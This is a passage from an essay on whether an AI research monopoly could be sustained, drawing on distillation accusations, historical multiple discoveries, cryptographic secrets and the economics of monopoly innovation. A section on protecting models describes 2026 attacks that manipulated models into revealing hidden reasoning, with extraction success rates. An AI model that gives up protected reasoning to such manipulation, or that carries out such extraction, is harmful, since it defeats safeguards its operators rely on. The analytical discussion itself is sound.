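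The agencies' evidence that distillation is the "core" is weaker. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and some of their dates conflict with the models' release dates. They say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1, so they could only have helped with later versions.

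DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation of this kind during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The company told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which AI had written. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, could not rule out copying. But other laboratories had reproduced the method, and he thought it was probably good enough to work without OpenAI's data. Neither statement covers what DeepSeek did later.

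The number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much distillation contributed. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. But a late stage of training can need far less material. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples in one such stage for R1, so 150,000 good answers could make a noticeable difference there, and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could make a much larger one.

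Anthropic argues that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It also has an interest in saying so, because it competes with the companies and supports limits on selling chips to China. Distillation may well have helped them, but nobody has shown publicly how far behind they would be without it. Copying is also hard to distinguish from normal practice, an issue Fortune (2026) raised about Anthropic's accusations.

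### Can the monopolist sell a model and still protect it?

The agencies advise companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. The last measure could harm honest customers, who would unknowingly get worse answers if a company mistook them for copiers.

Even hidden reasoning has leaked. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, that manipulated models into revealing it. In August, researchers found a related weakness at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that let one model reveal another's protected reasoning. In October, the security company Xint disclosed another flaw that exposed hidden reasoning at OpenAI, three days after OpenAI had fixed it (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*). Xint did not train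 a model on the reasoning it extracted, so it did not show how much that reasoning would help a rival.

OpenAI's defences have improved quickly. O'Shei reports that in one internal test, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. But attackers can make many attempts, and at 0.2%, 16 million attempts would still yield 32,000 pieces of reasoning if nobody blocked the accounts. O'Shei also objects that customers need to see an agent's reasoning because it often shows the first sign that the agent is going wrong. A company that hides this reasoning gives them a less trustworthy product.

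### Keeping the best models at home

A monopolist that can't stop rivals from copying the models it sells could keep its best models for its own use and sell older ones. If a rival relies on copying and takes two months to copy each model, it is about two months behind a monopolist that releases models as soon as they are ready. If the monopolist waits nine months before each release, the rival is about eleven months behind, and further if its copies are poor.

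Withholding a model also stops rivals from using it in their own work. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. A company that sold access to an AI researcher would be selling research to its competitors, even if they never copied the model. It could forbid competitors to use the model for research, but a rival that bought access through a reseller would look like any other customer.

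How much revenue the monopolist loses by holding back its newest models depends on its lead. If a company is a year ahead and sells a nine-month-old model, that model is still the best on the market, and the company loses only the extra that customers would have paid for a better one. If it is only three months ahead, the same delay puts its product six months behind its competitor's. Customers would leave, and their money would help pay for the competitor's research. Holding models back is therefore cheapest for a company that is already close to a monopoly, and least useful to a company still trying to become a monopoly.

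The company would also lose feedback. Customers try things that no tester would think of, and they complain when a model fails. Releasing an older model would still show the company what customers want, but not where its newest model goes wrong. This probably matters less for a model that does research than for one meant to treat patients or run a factory, because the monopolist's own laboratory is the research model's main user and can record every failure.

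To keep rivals from learning from its products, a country that leads in AI would have to give up much more than software sales. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson points out that AI can supply expertise, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside any one country. American AI systems might teach German workers to build new robots in German factories. Both sides would profit, but the robots and much of the practical experience would be in Germany. If the United States banned such sales, its companies would lose a lot of revenue, and some of their customers might switch to Chinese competitors.

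### Who could afford it?

A listed company would find it hard to withhold its best models for long. Its shareholders expect it to sell its best product, and it would have to explain why its costs were rising while its sales were not. It could justify a delay more easily than permanent secrecy, for instance by arguing that using the better model for research would earn more later.

A state can fund the technology from taxes, so it doesn't need to profit from it. The United States, for example, never tried to sell atomic bombs. But the United States would have to stop private companies from selling AI that foreigners wanted to buy, and Davidson doubts that the country is united enough to do so. He thinks such an effort is more likely from a small group that had seized power, or from the United States and its allies acting together against authoritarian countries. Limits on exporting AI chips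 are already a step towards that kind of joint action.

A ruler with oil money might find it easiest to withhold products, since he has no shareholders and could ignore exporters who complained. He might also use the AI to make money in ways that give competitors little to study, such as trading on financial markets.

| Monopolist | How it could pay | What would push it to release the model |
|---|---|---|
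| Listed company | Sales of older models, money already raised | Shareholders, competitors with newer products |
| State | Taxes | Companies that lose sales, allies who want access |
| Group of allied states | Taxes, trade within the group | Any member that would profit from selling outside it |
| Ruler with other income | Oil, trading profits | Need for foreign chips, parts and expertise |

### Goods designed by AI

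A monopolist that never sold access to its AI would probably still want to use or sell what the AI designed. Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to stop another country from obtaining a chip, phone or robot and taking it apart. A rival can obtain even a weapon that is not for sale, as happened with the B-29.

A product such as a drug would reveal less about the research behind it than a model's answers do. A chemist can work out the structure of a new drug from a pill, but the pill contains no record of the thousands of compounds that failed, or of how the AI chose among them. A rival could copy the drug and still be unable to discover the next one. The monopolist might therefore lose its monopoly on each product fairly quickly while keeping its monopoly on the research.

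Rivals could also use AI to copy products faster. Tupolev needed a thousand draftsmen to record the parts of one aircraft, and an AI system with cameras and measuring equipment could presumably do most of that work. It could also suggest how the original factory might have made each part. The rival would still need factories able to make the parts, and as the tyres show, a copier can have a part in hand and still be unable to produce it.

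## Would rivals make the same discoveries on their own?

Even if a monopolist kept its products at home, dismissed its researchers and locked up its weights, a rival could still make the same discovery in its own laboratory. The monopolist can only slow its rivals, by publishing less for them to build on or by restricting their access to chips and other equipment. Restricting equipment usually takes a government's help.

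### How often do people discover the same thing?

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In most cases they did so within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. The usual explanation is that inventors combine existing ideas and devices, so once these are available, several people are likely to put them together.

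Brian Potter gives some well-known examples in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each invented the jet engine in the 1930s, in countries that would soon be at war.

The sociologist Robert Merton called independent discoveries of the same thing "multiples" and argued in 1961 that they were the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries seem to have had only one discoverer because everyone else working on the problem gave up when someone published first. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples in detail. About 20% of the repeats came within a year of the first discovery and another 18% within two years, but 34% took ten years or more.

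These figures show why a monopolist can't plan around an average delay. If rivals had the same chance of making any given discovery every year, the chance that it was still unmatched after t years would be

e^(−λt),

where λ is the yearly rate of rediscovery. For 34% to last ten years, λ would have to be about 0.11, and rivals would match only 19% of discoveries within two years. In Merton's sample they matched 38%. Some discoveries are evidently within many people's reach at once, while others are not, and a monopolist may not know which kind it has.

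Lists of discoveries made independently by several people exaggerate how common rediscovery is, because they leave out discoveries that nobody repeated. They also count rather different things as the same invention. Kevin Kelly mentions in *Progression of the Inevitable* that historians have found 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, but a rival whose bulb burned out within minutes would not have broken Edison's monopoly. Kelly also concedes that proving an invention inevitable would require re-running history and getting the same result.

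The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a cleaner way to identify cases where teams made the same discovery independently. Biologists who work out a protein's structure deposit it in a shared database, which usually keeps it confidential until their paper appears. If two teams deposited the same structure before either became public, neither could have copied it from the database. Hill and Stein found many such races. The losing papers still received about 45% of the citations that went to the pair.

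Related research on structural biology found that the most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and that teams rushed those projects and did them less carefully. The discoveries a monopolist most wants to keep to itself may therefore be ones others are already pursuing. But structural biologists read the same journals, use similar equipment and largely agree on which proteins matter, whereas rivals of a secretive monopolist would have less in common with it each year.

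### Secrets that outsiders found anyway

Cryptography offers a better test, because intelligence agencies worked in real secrecy and later revealed when they made their discoveries. Traditionally, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message and unlocks it with a second, private key.

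James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, devised one in November 1973, soon after a colleague described the problem to him. A few weeks later, Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ made little use of these ideas, which required a lot of computing power for the time, and did not disclose them until 1997.

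By then they were in use around the world. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the general idea and Williamson's method in 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same system as Cocks. Their version, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely slow. There is no sign that any of the five had heard of the British work.

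Another secret lasted much longer. In 1974 IBM was designing what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher for ordinary use. The designers knew of an attack that later became famous as differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ that can reveal the key. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that they had strengthened DES against this attack. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the reasons for their design choices secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack.

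Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990 and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. DES had been designed to resist the attack, and its design had been public for about 15 years, but nobody outside IBM and the NSA had worked the attack out in that time. Few academics studied ciphers in the 1970s, and they had no reason to suspect that this attack existed.

The hydrogen bomb was a larger project with a much more determined rival. In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam realised that radiation from an atomic bomb could compress a separate stage of fusion fuel. The United States tested the principle in November 1952. In 1953 Andrei Sakharov and his Soviet colleagues tested a weaker design of their own, similar to one Teller had considered in 1946. They reached the two-stage principle in the spring of 1954 and tested a bomb based on it in November 1955.

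The Soviet work was not completely independent. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas about hydrogen bombs, but British police arrested him a year before Teller and Ulam's breakthrough. The Soviets also learned from the American test that a very large fusion explosion was possible. Britain, which American law had barred from receiving nuclear secrets, successfully tested its own two-stage bomb in 1957.

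| Secret discovery | When the monopolist had it | When outsiders had it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
| The system later called RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | Just over 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | 1951 | 1954 | About 3 years |

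Historians can measure a delay only if outsiders eventually made the discovery and the original owner admitted having made it earlier. The table would therefore omit any discovery that an agency still keeps secret and nobody else has made. Even the shortest of these delays would be an enormous lead in today's AI industry. But the outsiders in these cases worked at human speed, and a modern rival would have AI systems to help.

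### Knowing that it can be done

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, started the Nth Country Experiment to learn whether a country with no access to nuclear secrets could design an atomic bomb. The lab gave the job to physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn.

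The physicists could use only published information. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been. They chose plutonium implosion over the simpler uranium design, partly because it was a harder problem. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

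The physicists did not produce plutonium or build the bomb. They got their experimental results without building apparatus or repeating failed tests, so a real country would have needed many more people. They also had a great advantage over the scientists at Los Alamos, because they already knew that implosion worked from the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

A simple calculation shows why such knowledge is so valuable. Suppose a rival can think of ten ways to build something, and each takes a year to try. If the thing is possible at all, exactly one of the ten will work, but the rival puts the chance that it is possible at only 20%. After five failures, that chance has fallen to

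(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%,

and the sixth attempt has only about a 2% chance of success. Most sponsors would have stopped paying by then. If the rival learns that the monopolist has succeeded, the sixth attempt has a 20% chance, and success is at most five years away. A hint about the method helps further. If it rules out five of the ten approaches before the rival starts, the average search takes three years instead of five and a half.

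A monopolist that uses its technology openly reveals that a solution exists, though IBM managed to strengthen the DES cipher without revealing why. Knowing that a solution exists may not be enough for rivals to find it. GCHQ's mathematicians had Ellis's proof that public-key encryption was possible for more than three years before Cocks found a practical method.

### Two companies find flaws in the same year

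In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks on cryptographic systems that Anthropic's researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature system designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither threatened any system in use, but any competitor that read the post learned that AI could find such attacks.

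Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that by November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to attack 1024-bit RSA keys with fewer resources. These keys are old, and the longer keys now in normal use remain secure against the agents' methods.

Then, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had been there for anyone to find since the systems were designed. The companies had reported them to the US government, which on 2 December had urged a faster move to newer standards that the findings don't affect. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which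 even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

This is the most worrying evidence from 2026 for a would-be monopolist. Both companies became able to find such weaknesses within what they call "recent months", although neither had published its method. Neither would have been the only one with this ability for long.

However, the two companies may have found different weaknesses, since they have not named the affected systems. They are also withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't measure the delay as they can for GCHQ. The companies also weren't working in isolation. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, researchers still move between the two, and both could read Anthropic's July results. Their models had probably been trained on much of the same published mathematics.

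The companies expect others to follow, since they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, likewise argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. The history of her field supports her. The argument also suits the companies, because it gives them a reason to continue the research.

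Factoring records fell even closer together. The record for the RSA challenge numbers, a public set of test problems, had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, who works for the AI company Cognition, announced that he had factored an 862-bit number from the set (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026). Scientific American at first thought he had done it without AI, but *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo) later reported that AI agents had helped. Sixteen days after Lu's announcement, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both prime factors.

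These records are better evidence about engineering than about discovery. According to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), Weis had Claude adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, the chips that AI companies use. The calculation ran for ten days on up to 2,048 otherwise idle chips and did not use a fundamentally faster method. If it finished on the day of the announcement, it began after Lu had published his result, so Weis may already have known that the record could be broken. Still, a company that relied on being the only one able to do such a calculation would have lost that advantage in about two weeks.

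### How far behind are the followers?

A broader measure of how quickly rivals catch up is the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the leaders on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimates cover different periods and sets of models, so they don't contradict each other. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were still some months behind.

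*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also describes a shrinking gap. It compares 47 models, 23 of them open, using ratings from people who saw two anonymous answers and chose the better one. The scores end in August 2025 and are a poor measure of research ability, since someone comparing two answers to an everyday question may not notice which model could solve a harder problem.

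This gap reflects copying and export controls as well as independent rediscovery. Chinese companies have learned from published papers and, if the accusations of distillation are even partly true, from American models. Without any copying, the gap would be longer. But American export controls have limited the chips they can buy, and a rival with as much computing power as the leader might have caught up sooner.

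Open-weight models also make rediscovery easier in other fields. A drug company or a small country doesn't have to train its own AI researchers if it can download a model that is good enough. Björkegren cites two studies in which open models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of similar ability. A monopolist with secret AI researchers would therefore compete against human scientists and many laboratories whose AI is a few months or a year behind its own.

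### What if only the leader can search that far?

In each of these cases the discoverers had roughly similar means, so it isn't surprising that they found similar things. Diffie and Hellman needed little more than paper and mathematical talent to match GCHQ. The Soviet Union had a large nuclear industry of its own when it matched the hydrogen bomb. Anthropic and OpenAI both had some of the world's best models and a vast number of chips. But a monopolist that alone had AI researchers, and far more computing power than anyone else, might make discoveries that its rivals could not match for a very long time.

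How long depends on how much it helps to have more researchers. Suppose the leader has k times as many AI researchers as a rival, all equally good. If the leader needs time T to make a discovery, the rival needs roughly

T × k^λ.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much additional researchers speed up the work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers take half as long. If λ is 0.5, halving the time takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for the same results. The table gives the rival's time for a discovery that took the leader six months.

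| Leader's researchers for each one of the rival's | Rival's time if λ = 1 | Rival's time if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 8 months |
| 10 | 5 years | 19 months |
| 100 | 50 years | 5 years |

A small advantage in numbers gives the leader little protection. A hundredfold advantage could keep a discovery out of a rival's reach for decades, but only if the research divides up very well and the rival's research capacity doesn't grow. It probably would grow. If it tripled every year, through cheaper chips and better public models, the rival would finish the 50-year search in less than four years. As with a stolen model, the rival's catching up would matter more to a ruler who wanted to be the only one with a weapon than to a company that had moved on to newer discoveries.

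These calculations assume that the rival's researchers are as good as the leader's. If they aren't, the monopoly is more likely to last, because some problems may defeat a weaker model however many copies work on them. Similarly, adding more people doesn't speed up work on a proof if none of them understands it.

The cost of a search also determines how many rivals can attempt it. Weis's calculation used about 30 years of one chip's time. If a chip cost $3 an hour to rent, the calculation would cost about $800,000, which thousands of companies could afford. A search a thousand times as large would cost $800 million, which only a few dozen companies and states could afford. Some AI training methods may show their value only in very large training runs, so a rival that can't afford such runs might test a good method on a small model and wrongly reject it. In drug research, by contrast, a rival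 with less computing power but better laboratories could sometimes win.

Secrecy would make the monopolist's lead harder to judge and to close. Researchers compare the models that companies have released, but a leader may have a much better one that it hasn't released. Anthropic and OpenAI made their December discoveries with unreleased models, so customers could not have known from the products on sale that such discoveries were possible. Both companies had such a model then, but next time only one of them might.

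The monopolist would also remove some of the conditions that made multiples so common. The inventors Ogburn and Thomas described drew on a common stock of published knowledge. If the leading laboratories stopped publishing, their rivals would have less of the knowledge they needed to make the same discoveries. If the rivals stopped publishing too, the leader would also lose access to their work, but its AI researchers could replace more of what it lost than its rivals could.

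### How to find out

The best evidence would come from dated records of secret discoveries. A company can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint of a document without revealing its contents. If it did this for each important internal result and released the documents years later, anyone could check how long outsiders had taken to match them. Anthropic and OpenAI could help by revealing, once it is safe, when each company found the weaknesses it did and whether both found the same ones. A research monopoly won't last if outsiders usually match discoveries within months, even when the leader has far more chips, but the monopolist is right to expect it to last if the delays grow steeply as the leader's share of computing power grows.

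A new version of the Nth Country Experiment could give an answer sooner. Researchers would take an open-weight model whose training ended before a particular discovery, tell it only that the result exists, and give it a fixed amount of computing power. They could repeat the test with ten and a hundred times as much computing power, and again without the hint. If the older model found the result with the hint and little computing power, then knowing that a result exists would help rivals almost as much as a leak. If it failed even with a hundred times the computing power, the discovery probably depended on having the better model.

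The results published in 2026 provide plenty of problems to try, although companies tend to publish the discoveries they least mind sharing. The monopolist could run the same test on its unpublished discoveries, using its rivals' public models. It might then know fairly well how long its lead would last, which its rivals could only guess.

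## Does a research monopoly stagnate without competitors?

A monopolist that knew how long its lead would last might be tempted to relax. A company with no competitors can make money without improving anything, and a ruler who hears only from his own laboratory may not notice when its research goes wrong. The monopolist might therefore lose its lead even if AI-run research stopped every leak, because its rivals would catch up while it made no progress.

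Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether monopolists slow down. They have said less about the weaker part of the argument, the claim that slowing down makes a monopolist lose its position.

### Why a monopolist might not bother

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist that improves its product partly replaces profits it already earns. Suppose it earns $80 million a year from its current product and would earn $100 million from a better one. The better product would add only $20 million a year to its profits. A newcomer that invented the better product and took over the whole market would gain the full $100 million. If the research cost the equivalent of $50 million a year, the newcomer would do it and the monopolist wouldn't. Economists call this the replacement effect.

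The American telephone monopoly AT&T seems to have behaved this way in the 1930s. Clarence Hickman, an engineer at its research arm, Bell Labs, had a working answering machine with magnetic tape by 1934, and the company shelved it. The historian Mark Clark found that managers feared people would use the telephone less if someone could record what they said. A company without a telephone business would not have had this worry.

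Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with some market power would do more research than small firms in fierce competition. He reasoned that expensive research pays only if the inventor can expect to be the only seller for a while. If competitors could copy every invention immediately, prices would fall to cost and inventors would not recover what they had spent on research.

Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues that Schumpeter's and Arrow's views are compatible, because Schumpeter was mostly concerned with the monopoly a firm hopes to win and Arrow with the one it already has. On Shapiro's account, a firm has most reason to innovate when better products would win or protect a lot of sales and competitors can't quickly copy them. A monopolist that stopped all leaks would be very well protected against copying, but if its rivals fell far behind as a result, it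 would have few sales left to win from them or lose to them.

A monopolist has a much stronger reason to invent when it expects a newcomer to enter its market. Suppose the old product could still compete with a better one developed by the newcomer.

| Who develops the better product | Monopolist's yearly profit | Newcomer's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $80 million | 0 |
| The monopolist | $100 million | 0 |
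| The newcomer | $35 million | $45 million |

Getting there first is now worth $65 million a year to the monopolist, which would make $100 million without competition and $35 million with it, but only $45 million to the newcomer. The monopolist will outbid the newcomer whenever competition would leave the two of them with less total profit than a monopolist could make alone, as it usually would.

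Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published this argument in 1982. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) lists the assumptions it needs, including that whoever spends the most on research almost certainly wins and that a patent then shuts everyone else out. Jennifer Reinganum showed that if research may fail and the new product would make the old one worthless, the monopolist spends less on research than a challenger and is more likely to be replaced. The monopolist keeps earning its $80 million until somebody succeeds, so it is in less of a hurry than a challenger that earns nothing. Gilbert replies that the monopolist can still spend more than twice as much as the challenger if the old product remains a close substitute for the new one.

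Pre-emption also requires a rival close enough to pre-empt. In some models of patent races, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader can then act as if it were alone. Gilbert compares the leader to the boat ahead in a sailing race, which only has to stop the others from passing and doesn't need more sail to do so. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes models in which even a tiny lead is enough to make the follower give up. These models assume that research is predictable. When it is uncertain, a follower has more reason to keep trying, and in simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski the leader sometimes eases off and relies on what it already knows while the follower works harder.

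If these models are right, a monopolist could slow down precisely because it had succeeded in keeping its secrets.

### Intel without AMD

The most detailed estimate for a high-technology industry supports Schumpeter. Intel and its smaller competitor AMD sold 95% of the processors in personal computers around 2000. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) modelled how the two companies set prices and research budgets and how customers decided when to upgrade. They fitted the model to quarterly data from 1993 to 2004, then ran it again as if AMD had never existed.

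In the model, the best available processor would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD. For that small gain, Intel would have spent $1.67 billion a quarter on research, twice what the two companies spent together. Prices would have been 50% higher, leaving consumers about $12 billion a year worse off overall.

Processors hardly wear out, which explains most of the result. Without competitors, Intel would still have had to compete with the chips it had already sold. To get their owners to upgrade, it would have had to make new chips much better, and without AMD it could have charged more for the improvement. With enough first-time buyers, this pressure would have weakened, and a monopolist would have innovated less than Intel and AMD did. The result also reverses if customers care a lot about quality and little about price.

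If an AI company rents out its model by the month, its customers, unlike Intel's, can't keep using last year's version, so the company doesn't have to win them over with a better one. In the economic model behind the Intel result, innovation falls when products wear out faster, and a monthly subscription is an extreme case of that. Organisations that buy AI to do research probably also care more about its quality than its price. Both differences make the Intel result a poor guide to an AI monopoly.

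One of Goettler and Gordon's simulations comes closer to a world without leaks. In it, Intel had an equally good competitor, but the two firms could not learn from each other. Eventually one fell so far behind that it stopped innovating, and the leader, no longer threatened, cut its research. When a moderate amount of knowledge leaked, both firms stayed competitive and progress was faster than under a monopoly.

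These are results from a model, and nobody has observed the processor industry without AMD. The model also assumes that companies always try to maximise profit. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) mentions an older suspicion, in the economist John Hicks's words, that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Shareholders can't see everything managers do, and managers who don't fear bankruptcy may not try very hard.

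### What happens across industries

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) compared 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994, using 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how small the firms' profit margins were. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell.

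They explain the shape by how close competitors are to one another. When two firms are evenly matched, competition reduces their current profits, so each tries to escape it by getting ahead. A firm that is behind has little profit to protect, and fierce competition reduces what it would gain by catching up. Moderate competition encourages evenly matched firms to get ahead without discouraging too much of the effort to catch up.

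The fitted curve peaks at an average profit margin of about 5%. At 10%, it predicts a little over a third less innovation. To check that innovation wasn't driving competition instead, Aghion and colleagues used changes that governments had imposed for other reasons, such as privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the opening of the European single market, and got a similar curve. But half of their observations had margins below about 5%, and a true monopolist's could be many times higher, so extending the curve that far would be guesswork.

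According to Noahpinion's *A Nobel for thinking about long-term growth*, some later studies designed to separate cause from effect support the upside-down U and others don't find it. In the 1990s, Griffith, Van Reenen and Richard Blundell studied a different set of British data. They found that more competitive industries produced more innovations, but that within an industry, the firms with the largest market shares tended to be the most innovative.

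The evidence from AT&T's telephone monopoly, the Bell System, is also inconclusive. Bell Labs was still innovating in 1947, when it invented the transistor. The US government accused Bell of shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market, and a 1956 settlement forced the company to license all its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents that other companies owned.

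Over the next five years, other companies' patents cited Bell's 17% more often than they otherwise would have, about 1,000 additional citations. VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* gives this figure and estimates that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. Start-ups accounted for much of the increase. But the increase in innovation lasted only outside telecommunications, in industries where Bell held patents but sold little. In telecommunications, free patents made no lasting difference because Bell was still so dominant. The study measures what outsiders did with Bell's ideas, so it can't show whether Bell's own research would have been faster with competitors.

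This evidence suggests that monopolists keep innovating when a rival or their own old products still threaten their income, and that a monopolist facing neither threat might slow down. None of it supports a general rule that monopolists stop innovating.

### What secrecy costs its owner

Intel and Bell patented their inventions, so everyone could read how they worked. A secretive monopolist would lose whatever outsiders might have added.

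During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications kept secret, about one in every 25 filed. They covered many fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Applicants could not appeal or publish their inventions, though they could offer them to the government. The Patent Office lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945, so *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) could compare inventions that had stayed secret for different lengths of time.

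Firms that received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and for those without government research contracts. Gross also searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical company, for technical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946.

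Secrecy also reduced later inventions by others. Among firms outside the wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which had usually stayed secret for years. Gross thinks the longer secrecy prevented a generation of inventions that would have built on the earlier patents. But the orders did keep the technology hidden, as new terms from the secret patents rarely appeared in print until the war was over.

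Secrecy would harm a monopolist less than it harmed the wartime firms, which suffered mainly because they couldn't sell their own inventions. A monopolist can use its secrets as it likes. It would still lose the improvements that outsiders would have made, though its AI researchers could probably make many of them.

A secret can also become so closely held that its owner loses it. Byzantine ships first used Greek fire, a liquid that burned on water, against Arab fleets in the 670s. Early in the ninth century, the Bulgarians captured 36 of the tubes that sprayed it and a stock of the liquid, but they apparently never managed to use them. In the tenth century, the emperor Constantine VII told his son never to give it to foreigners, whatever they offered. Secrecy preserved the monopoly for about 500 years, but by 1204, when crusaders sacked Constantinople, the Byzantines themselves seem to have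 lost the weapon. Historians still don't know the recipe, and they aren't sure why it disappeared, since the empire may also have lost access to the oil it needed.

American engineers had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a warhead material. According to an account Los Alamos published in 2009, they reconstructed the old process from surviving records, but the product still wasn't right. They eventually discovered that a modern cleaning step was removing an impurity the material needed. The original workers had used less pure ingredients and never realised that this mattered, so better security or record-keeping alone would not have preserved the recipe.

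### A ruler who protects a mistake

A company that backs a bad theory loses money, and its managers may lose their jobs, but a ruler can keep backing one by punishing its critics.

The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and promised much larger harvests from methods such as chilling seeds before sowing them. He believed that plants could pass on changes they acquired this way. Stalin supported him. In 1940 the secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, who died in prison three years later. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had edited. Universities and institutes soon stopped teaching genetics, and many geneticists lost their jobs. Lysenko remained powerful until Nikita Khrushchev, who had also protected him, lost office in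 1964.

The same thing nearly happened to Soviet physics. Early in 1949, officials were planning a conference to condemn Western ideas in physics, including parts of relativity and quantum mechanics, but they called it off. According to a well-known account, Beria had asked Kurchatov whether the bomb project could do without these theories, and Kurchatov had said it could not.

Soviet farming had foreign rivals too, and American farmers were already growing hybrid maize bred by geneticists. Yet this did little to save Soviet genetics. A poor harvest has many possible causes, so Lysenko could blame the weather or saboteurs. But everyone would know at once if a bomb failed to explode, and the Americans already had working bombs. Competition seems to have corrected Stalin only where failure was obvious and personally dangerous to him. Without a rival, he would have had less to fear from a failed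 bomb and less reason to listen to Kurchatov.

### What would AI researchers change?

AI would weaken some causes of stagnation. If AI workers cut the cost of the research in Arrow's example from $50 million a year to $10 million, the monopolist's gain of $20 million would be enough to justify it. The real saving would depend on how much the monopolist could have earned by renting its chips to customers instead of using them for research. Research could still look expensive to a company short of computing power.

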